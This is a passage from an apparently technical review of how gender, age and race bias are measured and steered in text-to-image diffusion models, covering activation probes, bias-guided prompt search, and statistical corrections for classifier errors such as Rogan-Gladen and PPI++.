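In the same study, the overall layout was largely fixed within the first 10% to 20% of steps. When the prompt specified one gender for the early steps and the other for the rest, three of the four generators drew the requested gender in only 50% to 81% of pictures. An explicit prompt can therefore shape the picture before the point where Zaleska and colleagues began steering.

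Despite the differences in activations, probes from the two kinds of prompt steered gender about equally well:

| Training prompts | FD | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.089 | 0.883 |
| Explicit | 0.087 | 0.850 |

The difference of 0.002 in FD is too small to be meaningful, since minor variations of the method gave values from 0.08 to 0.094. The explicit row also matches the gender result in the study's main comparison with other methods. That result therefore seems to come from probes trained on explicit prompts, although the method's stated advantage is that it doesn't need such prompts.

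Both findings can hold because the activations may encode gender and the kind of prompt separately. Suppose the activations for each picture are two numbers, which are (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men with neutral prompts, and (1, 1) for women and (−1, 1) for men with explicit prompts. A probe can identify the kind of prompt perfectly from the second number. Within each kind, only the first number differs between women and men, so a gender probe trained on either kind will use only that number, and the two gender probes will steer identically.

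The explicit prompts might also leave a different trace for each gender, so that women are at (1, 1) and men at (−1, −1). A maximum-margin probe trained on these prompts would give both numbers equal weight. Steering with it would still move the first number in the right direction but would also change the second, which could explain why steering with the explicit probes altered the pictures more.

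The two probes could steer equally well and still differ in how accurately they count men and women. Steering uses only a probe's weights, while counting also depends on the constant b, which sets the cut-off. An ideal probe would be 70.5% accurate if neutral and explicit pictures of women differed by about 1.1 standard deviations. In the worst case, that whole difference lies along the gender probe's direction.

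For example, suppose that on explicit prompts women score on average two standard deviations above the cut-off and men two below, so the probe misclassifies about 2% of each. If women from neutral prompts scored 1.1 standard deviations lower, the probe would misclassify 18% of them as men. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, it would classify only 42% as women. The AUC would hardly fall, and steering along the probe's weights would work as before.

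The results of Parihar and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because their method does depend on the cut-off. They trained their head on explicit prompts, but when they used its estimates to balance pictures of doctors, another classifier also found the result almost even. The FD of 0.222 in the later test on four occupations is less reassuring, although the guidance may have been too weak. The direct test would be to train a probe on explicit prompts, have people label pictures generated from neutral prompts, and report the probe's accuracy for each gender. The pictures should include people at work, because Chakraborty and colleagues found the difference in posture only when the prompt named an occupation, so a probe trained on plain portraits would not have seen it.

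### Grey hair in place of age

Neutral prompts rarely produce images of some groups. About 95% of people in the occupation pictures were classified as adults between 20 and 59, which corresponds to the original FD of 0.752 for age. Zaleska and colleagues could not get enough images of old people from neutral prompts to train an age probe, so they added prompts such as "a person with gray hair".

This makes grey hair an effective shortcut for identifying old people. If 900 of 1,000 old people in the training data came from prompts that named grey hair, a probe that detected only grey hair would find at least 90% of them. It would miss old people with dyed hair or no hair, and it would classify a grey-haired 35-year-old as old. Naming the hair colour also reintroduces the trace of the prompt that neutral prompts were meant to avoid.

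Steering might not reveal the problem. If the direction mainly adds grey hair, and the classifier that scores the pictures uses grey hair as a sign of age, the FD will improve. People also judge age by hair colour, so the pictures might look convincing to them too. Researchers could check the probe on prompts that separate the two features, such as "a young person with gray hair" and "an old person with black hair". For training, they could generate many more pictures from neutral prompts and keep the few that show old people. This takes more computing time but adds no words to the prompt.

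### Errors inherited from the labels

A probe can be more reliable than the labels it was trained on only if the errors in those labels are random. If CLIP mislabelled a random tenth of the women, the mistakes would mostly average out, because no feature of the pictures would predict them. Systematic errors, such as labelling short-haired women as men, carry over to the probe.

If a probe agrees with the labels on 95% of pictures and 90% of the labels are right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how much the probe's errors overlap with the labels' errors. Only separate labels, preferably from people, can narrow that range.

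Scoring a probe's results with a different classifier from the one used to train it can reveal errors that the probe learned from the first. Zaleska and colleagues trained on CLIP's labels and scored the steered pictures with FairFace, a widely used classifier for gender, age and race. Shi and colleagues, in one experiment on a generator without text prompts, used FairFace both to train the probe and to score the pictures. Their FD of 0.002 for gender therefore shows that the pictures were balanced according to FairFace's labels, but it would not reveal a mistake shared by FairFace and the probe.

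Two classifiers can still fail on the same group. In *Probing intrinsic bias* (2026), FairFace failed to detect 69% of the Native American faces generated by SDXL and misclassified many of the others. Part of the reason is that FairFace's data has no Native American category. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) lists the seven races in that data as Black, East Asian, Indian, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White. A classifier limited to these must mislabel any Native American face it detects.

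The failures to detect any face need another explanation. If the prompts named the group, SDXL may have drawn stereotyped pictures, with headdresses or face paint, that made faces harder to detect. The 69% would then reflect how SDXL depicts Native Americans as much as how well FairFace recognises them.

A probe trained on FairFace's labels would have no Native American class. Its training data would also leave out most Native American faces, because FairFace doesn't detect them, so nobody would notice from its test accuracy that it fails on them. The faces that FairFace does detect would be counted in other groups, making the bias rates for those groups wrong too. Someone who knew how often this happened could partly correct the counts, but they couldn't recover a group that the labels don't include.

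The debiasing studies use even fewer categories. DiffLens and Zaleska and colleagues classify people only as white, Black, Asian or Indian, and *Debias Anything* (2026) still uses the same four categories. A generator could therefore get a perfect score on race without ever producing an image of someone who looks Native American.

### Measuring bias without an image classifier

*Probing intrinsic bias* proposes comparing the generator's own activations instead of using outside classifiers. It measures how similar the activations are, at various layers and steps, when SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures with different attributes. For example, one could check whether the activations for "a doctor" are closer to those for "a white doctor" or "a Native American doctor". The method doesn't need a classifier trained for either group, so it can cover groups that FairFace can't recognise.

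However, two prompts may produce similar activations for reasons other than race, such as white coats and hospital corridors in both pictures or similar wording in the prompts. If SDXL draws Native Americans outdoors and doctors indoors, the background could account for much of the difference in their activations. Average similarity also doesn't measure the rate of bias. An auditor might learn from it that "a doctor" is closer to "a white doctor", but not whether the generator would draw 60 or 95 white doctors out of 100.

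At specific layers and steps, trends in similarity correlate with the categories that external classifiers use. This is useful evidence that the measure is related to the racial categories those classifiers assign. But it relies on the classifiers that the method is supposed to replace, and it can only cover groups that they recognise. FairFace has no category for Native Americans, so agreement with it would be a bad sign for that group. A search over many layers and steps may also turn up some good correlations by chance, so researchers should choose the layers on one set of groups and test them on another.

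Researchers could test the method by leaving out a group that classifiers recognise well, such as Black people, and choosing the layers and steps using only the remaining groups. They could then generate pictures from a range of new prompts, have people label them, and check whether the similarity scores predict how often Black people appear. If the scores did so for several left-out groups in turn, that would give some reason to trust them for Native Americans, and a few hundred hand-labelled pictures from SDXL could confirm it.

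The same hand-labelled pictures could also test an ordinary probe trained on the generator's activations. Plitsis and colleagues already use small classifiers of this kind to search for biased prompts, so it would be useful to know which groups the classifiers get wrong.

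## Using probes to search for prompts that produce skewed images

Auditors usually test an image generator on prompts they have written themselves, so they tend to find the biases they already suspected. Plitsis and colleagues automated the search for prompts with a method called Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS). A language model describes a person without stating the person's gender or race, and a probe inside the image generator steers the language model towards wordings that produce, for example, men. A separate image classifier counts the men and women in the finished pictures, so the probe's mistakes can misdirect the search but don't directly affect the measured bias rate.

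### How the search works

The language model is Mistral 7B. Its instructions ask for one sentence describing a photo of a person, with no mention of gender. The sentence starts with "A photo of a person working as a", and the program adds up to 20 tokens, one at a time. At each step it draws 100 continuations from the likelier ones, scores them and keeps the best ten, a procedure known as beam search. The score of an unfinished prompt s is

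J = log P(s) + λ log((p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K)

P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the wording. Each p is the probe's estimate of the probability that a half-denoised picture shows the wanted attribute. Normally there are ten such pictures (K = 10), each generated from different random noise. The probes are the linear heads that Shi and colleagues trained on the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

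The weight λ sets how heavily the search favors a higher probe score over more likely wording. Suppose a common wording has a language-model probability of 0.20 and an average probe score of 0.60, while a rare wording has 0.01 and 0.80. The common wording leads by 3.00 on the language term, and the rare one leads by 0.288 × λ on the probe term. The rare wording's lead is 2.88 at λ = 10, so the common wording narrowly wins, but it grows to 28.8 at λ = 100, and the rare wording wins easily.

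A high λ therefore produces more skewed images but odder prompts, including one about a scientist "rugbyging over a complex laboratory equation". GPT-5 gave unguided prompts a plausibility score of 3.76 and those found at λ = 100 a score of 2.60.

Plitsis and colleagues give two different accounts of how often their program denoises pictures halfway. In their step-by-step algorithm, it denoises ten pictures halfway for every candidate wording. Their compute estimate assumes that it does this only once, then runs one further step for each candidate. Under that assumption, the search takes 100 × 10 × 20 = 20,000 passes through the generator's network, or about 2.4 minutes per prompt on an H100 chip. Denoising halfway for every candidate would take roughly 25 times as many passes.

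The difference affects what the probe can read. If the compute estimate describes the actual experiment, all the candidates share the same half-finished pictures, and only one step separates them. The probe would then mostly register how the new words change the activations, and much less how the person ends up looking. This would fit the paper's finding that the step at which the probe read the activations hardly mattered, although such probes are usually less accurate on noisier pictures.

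### What the probe added

For each experiment, Plitsis and colleagues produced 100 prompts, removed those that revealed the attribute, and generated ten new pictures from each remaining prompt. They labelled the faces with classifiers from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023).

They compared the search with using Mistral alone, either with the same neutral instructions or with instructions to bias the pictures subtly towards the target group while keeping the prompt neutral on the surface. The table gives the target group's share of the pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions, one fine-tuned by Shen and colleagues and one using Shi and colleagues' DiffLens method. Most of the 95% margins are between 0.03 and 0.06.

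| Generator | Target | Neutral instructions | Told to be biased | Probe guidance, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Men | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Original | Women | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Original | White | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Original | Black | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned | Men | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned | Women | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | White | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
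| Fine-tuned | Black | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DiffLens | Men | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| DiffLens | Women | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| DiffLens | White | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DiffLens | Black | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On the original model, guidance raised the share of men from 0.69 to 0.91 and the share of women from 0.27 to 0.66. But telling Mistral to favour men already gave a share of 0.85, so the probe added little for men. The probe was much more useful for groups the generator rarely draws. Telling Mistral to favour Black people had no effect, whereas guidance raised their share from 0.06 to 0.27.

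The search also showed that debiasing didn't fully carry over to new prompts. The fine-tuned model drew men 49% of the time on short, human-written prompts naming an occupation, 59% on Mistral's neutral prompts, and 76% on the guided ones. In a separate experiment, further training that included prompts found by the search lowered the share of men on guided prompts from 71% to 47%, so these prompts may help debias a model as well as test it.

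Guidance also raised the share of women when the prompt had to be about a single occupation, from 0.21 to 0.68 for engineers and from 0.52 to 0.87 for nurses.

The results for prompts about a person with an object are harder to interpret because the search mainly found prompts that produce a visible face. Without guidance, 10% of the pictures showed men and none showed women, presumably because the classifier found no usable face in the other 90%. With guidance, 54% showed men and 26% showed women. Men's share of the classified faces therefore fell from 100% to about 68%, even though their share of all pictures rose. For prompts about activities, by contrast, men's share of the classified people rose from half to about nine tenths.

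Another experiment used pictures of several people, although the probes were trained only on activations from pictures of one person. At λ = 100, the share of male faces rose from 0.61 to 0.78 when the search targeted men, and the share of female faces rose from 0.39 to 0.49 when it targeted women. The pictures had more than three faces on average, so the probes must respond to something that group pictures share with portraits. That could be the people's appearance or the effect of words that suggest men or women.

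### Where guidance gave little or nothing

Guidance towards white people seems to have backfired on the fine-tuned model, where their share was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for unguided prompts. The categories may not have matched. The probe learned "white" from prompts containing that word, but the classifier used to check the images also counts Middle Eastern and Latino people as white, so a search that avoided Latino-looking faces could lower the count. Fine-tuning had also changed the part of the generator that processes the prompt, so the probe was reading activations from a different model than the one it was trained on. That change can't fully explain the result, because the gender probe still worked for men on the same model.

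Under DiffLens, the share of Black people was 0.24 with or without guidance. DiffLens picks one of four racial groups at random and strengthens its features, by a factor of five for Black people. If this nearly always works, and the prompts otherwise produce few Black people, their share will stay close to a quarter whatever the prompt. But the human-written prompts gave 0.40 under DiffLens, so a quarter isn't a fixed limit. DiffLens also edits the middle block, whose activations the probe reads. If the probe reads them after the edit, its scores might mostly reflect the edit and so be similar for all the candidate prompts.

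The search gave mixed results on newer generators. Plitsis and colleagues trained new gender probes for each generator and tried several values of λ. The table uses whichever value worked best, which makes the search look slightly more effective than it is.

| Generator | Target | Neutral instructions | Told to be biased | Best result with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Men | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
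| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Women | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | Men | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| SDXL | Women | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Flux | Men | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Flux | Women | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Men | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Women | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, Mistral did better for both genders when told to be biased than when guided by a probe. These generators use a transformer instead of a U-Net and take a lot of compute to run, so Plitsis and colleagues scored each candidate prompt on a single noise sample (K = 1).

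Judging each wording by a single sample makes the search much less reliable. Suppose one wording produces men 70% of the time and another 50%, and the probe reads every picture correctly. If the program draws separate noise for each wording and breaks ties at random, it will pick the 50% wording 40% of the time with one picture each, but only 18% of the time with ten. A mistake at one token also affects the rest of the prompt. Raising λ can't fix this, because it gives more weight to the same noisy score. On Flux, the male share was lower at λ = 100 than at λ = 5.

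The probes may also have been worse. They read the transformer's middle-layer activations, averaged over all parts of the picture, and Plitsis and colleagues give no accuracy for them. Running the search on Flux with ten noise samples, even for only a few prompts, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Combining the two approaches would also be useful. Plitsis and colleagues guided Mistral only when it had neutral instructions. Guiding it after telling it to be biased would show whether a probe adds anything to the stereotypes a language model has already learned.

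### Prompts that give the attribute away

The easiest way to make an image generator draw a woman is to mention a woman. On the original model, 1% of unguided prompts revealed the person's gender. With the search at λ = 100, this rose to 17% when it aimed for men and 16% when it aimed for women. On SDXL at λ = 200, 36% of the prompts found when aiming for women revealed gender. Only the language term in the score works against such prompts, and its influence shrinks as λ grows.

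A method that relied more heavily on the probe did far worse. Plitsis and colleagues adapted PEZ, which directly adjusts a prompt's words to raise the probe's score. Of its prompts for the original model, 94% to 100% revealed the gender. Most were also unreadable.

Training the probes on explicit prompts may contribute to the problem. If the probes respond to the traces of gendered words, the search will favour words that leave similar traces.

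Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to filter out prompts containing pronouns, gendered names or other explicit signs of gender. The filter matters because if a prompt says "her" and the model produces a woman, the model has followed the prompt, which isn't evidence of bias. Yet one of their showcased prompts describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another describes an engineer in a red dress and a pearl. The dress doesn't state a gender, but few people would call the prompt neutral. A stricter filter would probably lower the share of women among the results. Reporting the share with and without such borderline prompts would show the size of the effect.

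### What a searched prompt says about bias

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will keep some because the probe overestimates their skew. Suppose the true male share across candidate prompts averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the probe's estimates add random errors with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, prompts that the probe scores at 90% will have a true average of only 80%, so half of the 20-point difference between their score and the overall average comes from errors.

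*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes the same kind of search, but for prompts whose pictures a given classifier labels badly. A search for biased prompts may find some of these prompts by accident.

Counting new pictures with a separate classifier removes the part of this error that is unique to the probe, but not the part that the probe and the classifier share. If half of the variance of the probe's errors in the example came from features that cause the same errors in the separate classifier, that classifier would give 85% for those prompts instead of the true 80%.

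Even a perfect count describes only the prompts that the search found. The figure of 91% men doesn't mean that Stable Diffusion 1.5 users will get men in 91% of their pictures. Estimating that would require a random sample of real users' prompts. The human-written occupation prompts gave 53% men, but this figure is also a poor guide to typical use, since it averages over occupations that lean strongly towards men or towards women. A search is better suited to showing that skewed prompts exist and that a debiased model still produces skewed images from them.

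Selection also affects the individual prompts chosen as examples. With ten pictures per prompt, a prompt that produces men 80% of the time in the long run will show ten men out of ten about 11% of the time. Anyone who picks the most extreme results from 100 prompts will therefore pick some that are extreme partly by chance. Plitsis and colleagues list a prompt for a violinist in a sunlit studio both as biased towards women and as balanced, based on five women in nine classified pictures.

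The claim that small changes in wording have large effects also rests on too few pictures. A medical professional with a stethoscope was male in six of nine pictures, and one with a clipboard was male in three of ten. If the object made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 13% of the time. Generating a few hundred pictures of each would settle the question and take little compute. The averages over 100 prompts are much more reliable because they use up to 1,000 new pictures and include the prompts that failed.

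*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for biased prompts without a probe. A language model writes a pool of prompts, and the program keeps the most biased ones, adds variations on them and some random new prompts, then repeats the process. To score a prompt, the program has the language model list different ways to picture it, such as nurses of various genders and races. CLIP then measures how closely the pictures generated from the prompt match these descriptions. If many descriptions have no good match, the prompt counts as biased.

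This method can reveal biases that nobody has a probe for, such as Flux's tendency to draw nurses in masks. On pictures of occupations, the ranking correlated at 0.72 with the real gender imbalance in those occupations in the United States. But CLIP both selects the prompts and gives them their final scores, so the worst-scoring prompts will include some that CLIP misjudges. The worst-scoring prompts therefore need an independent check as much as prompts found with a probe do.

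### Could both classifiers make the same mistakes?

The guiding probe and the checking classifier for gender appear to have little in common. The probe reads unfinished pictures from Stable Diffusion, and its labels come from the prompts. The checking classifier reads finished faces and was trained on CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. Errors in one set of labels therefore don't directly carry over to the other.

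The two classifiers could still rely on the same visible signs, such as the short hair and moustaches that the gender head responds to. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) examined a gender classifier trained on FairFace by editing two photographs, and suggests that it relies mainly on hairstyle and facial hair. Shortening the hair had more effect than adding makeup. Plitsis and colleagues used a different gender classifier, trained on celebrities, but it could easily have learned the same shortcut. If a prompt about a mechanic produced short-haired women in overalls, both classifiers might count them as men, and the search would favour that prompt.

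Training a second classifier doesn't always expose this kind of error. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion until a classifier labelled its images as balanced by gender, then measured the result with classifiers they had trained separately. When they changed the U-Net, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.22, about as low as the 0.23 they got by changing the text encoder. But the U-Net version sometimes produced people whom the classifier labelled as one gender and human viewers saw as the other, which the low gap didn't reveal.

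BGPS puts less pressure on its classifiers because it can change only the words of the prompt, and the checking classifier doesn't influence which words it chooses. The fine-tuned model in its tests also had a changed text encoder, an approach Shen and colleagues recommend partly because it avoids the problem. Still, their experience is a reason to have people look at some of the images.

### What human labels would show

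In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,000 generated pictures by hand and compared the results with those of seven automatic methods. One version of CLIP, meant to discard unclear pictures, also discarded 80.9% of the clear ones and overestimated a generator's bias by 26.95%. The best existing methods detected a face before classifying gender, as the classifiers in the BGPS tests do. Lyu and colleagues improved on these by also removing pictures with several faces, which reduced the difference from the human labels to between 0.47% and 1.23%.

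People couldn't determine a gender in 12.48% of the pictures because those pictures showed nobody, several people or no clear face. An automatic classifier may label such pictures anyway. This matters for prompts found by search, because a mask may hide the face in a picture of a welder or a surgeon.

Labelling by hand is feasible at this scale. Each BGPS experiment produced at most 1,000 pictures, while *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 pictures of hospital staff by hand. The researchers found the gender obvious in the vast majority and replaced only 68 pictures, because they showed nobody or both a man and a woman.

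The labellers should see guided and unguided pictures in random order and without the prompts, because someone who has just read "mechanic" may be more likely to see a man. The measured increase is roughly right if the checking classifier makes the same errors on both kinds of picture. If it mistakes more women for men in the guided pictures, the search has produced part of the increase by finding pictures that the classifier mislabels.

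Classifier errors are very unlikely to overturn the main gender result. For the whole rise in the share of men from 0.69 to 0.91 to be false, the classifier would have to label about seven in ten of the women in the guided pictures as men. The rise in the share of white people from 0.76 to 0.82 is less secure. Mislabelling a quarter of the people in the other groups as white would be enough to produce it, and people might disagree with the classifier about who counts as white.

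## How classifier errors change a measured bias rate

A classifier that misses 5% of women and mistakes 2% of men for women can overstate the share of women, understate it or get it exactly right, depending on the true share. The same arithmetic applies to a probe as to a classifier that sees the finished image.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a share p of the people in a set of pictures are women, and a classifier has a class accuracy of A for women and B for men. It correctly labels a share A of the women as women, and wrongly labels a share 1 − B of the men as women. So

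measured rate = pA + (1 − p)(1 − B)

With A = 0.95 and B = 0.98, a classifier applied to 600 women and 400 men labels 570 of the women and 8 of the men as women. The measured share of women is then 57.8% instead of 60%.

The two kinds of error cancel when the classifier misses as many women as it adds men, which happens at

p = (1 − B) / ((1 − A) + (1 − B))

In this example, the two kinds of error cancel out when about 29% of the people are women (0.02/0.07). The classifier reports too few women when the true share is higher and too many when it is lower. If only 2% of the people are women, it reports 3.9%, and half of the people it labels as women are men. When a group is rare, misclassified members of the majority therefore distort its measured share the most.

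If the accuracies are the same for two prompts, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured difference = (A + B − 1) × true difference

The factor A + B − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.93 here. If the classifier were 80% accurate for both groups, the factor would be 0.6, and a true gap of 50 percentage points between two prompts would measure as 30. The prompt with the higher true rate would still have the higher measured rate.

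This shrinkage makes strong bias look milder, which Teo and Cheung (2021) call the pinching effect in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Conversely, they found that a fair generator can look biased if the classifier recognises one group better than the other. One of their gender classifiers had class accuracies of 98% and 95%. By the formula, it would measure a balanced set as 51.5% to 48.5%.

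Other classifiers' accuracy varies much more between classes. Lyu and colleagues report accuracy for each class on their hand-labelled pictures, counting only the pictures each method kept. The last column below shows the formula's result for a balanced set.

| Method | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Measured share of women if the truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 46.4% |
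| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 44.8% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 41.3% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 39.5% |

All the tested methods recognised men more reliably than women. If FairFace has the same accuracies on other generators' pictures, a set that it labels as half women is really 56% women, and a truly balanced set would get a fairness discrepancy (FD) of 0.074. Zaleska and colleagues' steering reached an FD of 0.085 according to FairFace, and at that level the classifier's errors are about as large as the measured imbalance.

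Errors can also cancel in an average over many prompts. MiVOLO came within 0.93% of the true overall bias of the generator SDXL, the closest of the existing methods. But its error on single prompts averaged the equivalent of about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for FairFace. A classifier that misses women makes male-leaning prompts look more male and female-leaning prompts look less female, so the average can be nearly right even when most of the individual rates are wrong.

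### Hand-labelled pictures from three generators

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured how large these errors are. They had crowd workers label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators that take no text prompt, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and collected labels for about 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion. Then they compared the workers' labels with those of several image classifiers.

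According to the workers, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. The table shows the rate measured with each of five classifiers, before and after the correction described below.

| Classifier | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.653 | 0.645 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.947 | 0.983 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.607 | 0.637 |
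| ResNet-34 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.596 | 0.634 |
| VGG-16 | 0.801 | 0.919 | 0.532 | 0.636 |

ResNet-18 has an average accuracy of about 97%, but the bias rate it measured was 3.2 percentage points too low, a relative error of 4.98%. VGG-16 has an average accuracy of 86%, and its errors made a generator that draws nearly two women for every man look almost balanced.

The shrinkage was larger for age. Teo and colleagues assembled sets of celebrity photographs with known shares of young people, and labelled them with a classifier whose accuracies for the young and other groups were 74.9% and 85.2%. When one group's true share rose from 50% to 90%, its measured share rose from 45% to 69%. The measured change was 24 points instead of 40, as expected with a factor of 0.6.

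Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness are smaller than the 4.98% error. For gender, the reported relative improvement was 2.35% for a training method called importance weighting, and two later methods added further gains of 0.75% and 0.32%. But comparing these gains with the error casts too much doubt on them. If the same classifier scores both generators with the same accuracies, its errors shift both results in the same direction, and the true difference is slightly larger than the measured one.

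When Teo and colleagues re-tested importance weighting, the measured share of women fell from 72.7% to 68.0%, and the corrected share fell from 73.8% to 69.0%. The improvement was therefore real, and correcting for classifier errors hardly changed its size. Chance is a more obvious problem for the gain of 0.32%, which corresponds to a change in one group's share from about 57.6% to 57.4%. Two samples of 10,000 pictures from the same generator would often differ by more than that.

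### Undoing the error

If A and B are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

p = (measured − (1 − B)) / (A + B − 1)

For ResNet-18 this gives (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.93 = 0.638, close to the workers' 0.642. The correction also worked well for the other classifiers, although the published accuracies for VGG-16 give 0.626 instead of the 0.636 that Teo and colleagues report. For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, they replace A and B with a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each group, and solve one equation per label.

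Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Epidemiologists call A the sensitivity of the test and B its specificity.

Dividing by A + B − 1 also widens the margin of error. For ResNet-18, the correction moved Teo and colleagues' 95% interval from 0.602–0.618 to 0.629–0.646, which is only slightly wider and now includes the workers' figure. But they treated the accuracies A and B as known exactly. In practice, A and B are estimates from a limited number of labelled pictures, and any error in them carries over to the corrected rate.

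Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty. They studied language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong, which is the same problem with different labels. In terms of women and men, their variance is

variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + p²A(1 − A)/n_A + (1 − p)²B(1 − B)/n_B ] / (A + B − 1)²

Here m is the measured rate, n is the number of pictures the classifier labelled, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of hand-labelled pictures of women and men used to estimate the accuracies. Only the first term shrinks when the classifier labels more pictures. If ResNet-18's accuracies were estimated from 100 women and 100 men, the margin would stay above 3 percentage points even with a million generated pictures.

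The formula also shows how best to divide labels between women and men. ResNet-18 makes more mistakes on women, and StyleGAN2 generates more women, so the uncertainty in A matters more than the uncertainty in B. With 200 labels, the best split would be about 150 images of women and 50 of men. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each first to decide how to divide the rest.

Simulation is an alternative to the variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study of scientific peer review, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the reviewed papers and drawing new accuracies at random around the observed ones. They used the middle 95% of the results as the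 interval.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

People's labels can do more than measure a classifier's accuracy. If they cover a random sample of the pictures in question, they already give an estimate of the true rate, and the classifier only has to improve it:

p = h + λ(m − m_h)

Here h is the share of women in the hand-labelled sample according to the human labels, m_h is the classifier's figure for the same sample, and m is its figure for all the pictures. The weight λ sets how much the classifier's figures affect the estimate.

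Suppose people label 200 pictures and see 120 women. A probe labels 106 of these women and 6 of the 80 men as women, so h is 60% and m_h is 56%. The probe then labels 58% of 10,000 further pictures as women. Because this is higher than 56%, it suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too few women, and λ sets how far to raise the estimate above 60%.

- With λ = 0, the estimate stays at 60% and the probe's labels go unused.
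- With λ = 1/(A + B − 1), here 1.24, the result is 62.5%, the same as from Rogan and Gladen's correction.
- With λ = 0.79, which gives nearly the smallest variance here, the result is 61.6%.

A method called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why this is safer with a bad classifier. As A + B − 1 approaches zero, the best λ also approaches zero and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, whereas Rogan and Gladen's λ grows without limit.

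Another method uses the share of pictures labelled "woman" that really show women, and the share of those labelled "man" that show women. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives its general formula. In the example, 106 of the 112 people the probe labels as women are women, as are 14 of the 88 it labels as men. Applying these shares to the 10,000 pictures gives 61.6% again. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ and a method of this second kind are both more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction.

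The next table compares 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a set with 63.8% women. The classifier labels 1,000 pictures and people label 200.

| Method | A = 0.947, B = 0.983 | A = B = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, uncorrected | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, accuracies known exactly | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, accuracies from 100 women and 100 men | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Random sample of 200 human labels alone | 6.7 | 6.7 |
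| The same human labels combined with the classifier (PPI++) | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The uncorrected margins are the smallest, but only because they leave out the systematic error. With the weaker classifier, the uncorrected rate would be 58.3% with a margin of 3.1 points, a range that would not include the true rate. For such a classifier, using the 200 human labels alone would be better than applying Rogan and Gladen's correction, and using PPI++ would be better than either.

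However, PPI++ needs human labels from the same kind of pictures as the ones being counted. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because it still works if the labelled set has a different share of women. An auditor could estimate A and B on a balanced set and use them for a generator whose pictures show 90% men. This is valid only if the classifier is as accurate on women in one set as in the other, and the same holds for men.

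### A stereotype made by the classifier

In an invented example where that condition fails, an image generator draws as many women as men for both "engineer" and "nurse". A probe misclassifies 30% of the female engineers as men and 30% of the male nurses as women, and makes no other mistakes. The audit will then show that 65% of the engineers are men and 65% of the nurses are women. The generator has no gender bias for these prompts, so the measured bias comes entirely from the probe's errors.

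The probe's overall accuracy is 85%. With equal numbers of engineers and nurses, its class accuracies are also 85% for women and 85% for men. Correcting the rates with these figures makes them worse:

| | True share of women | Measured | Corrected with overall accuracies | Corrected with each occupation's accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 35% | 29% | 50% |
| Nurses | 50% | 65% | 71% | 50% |

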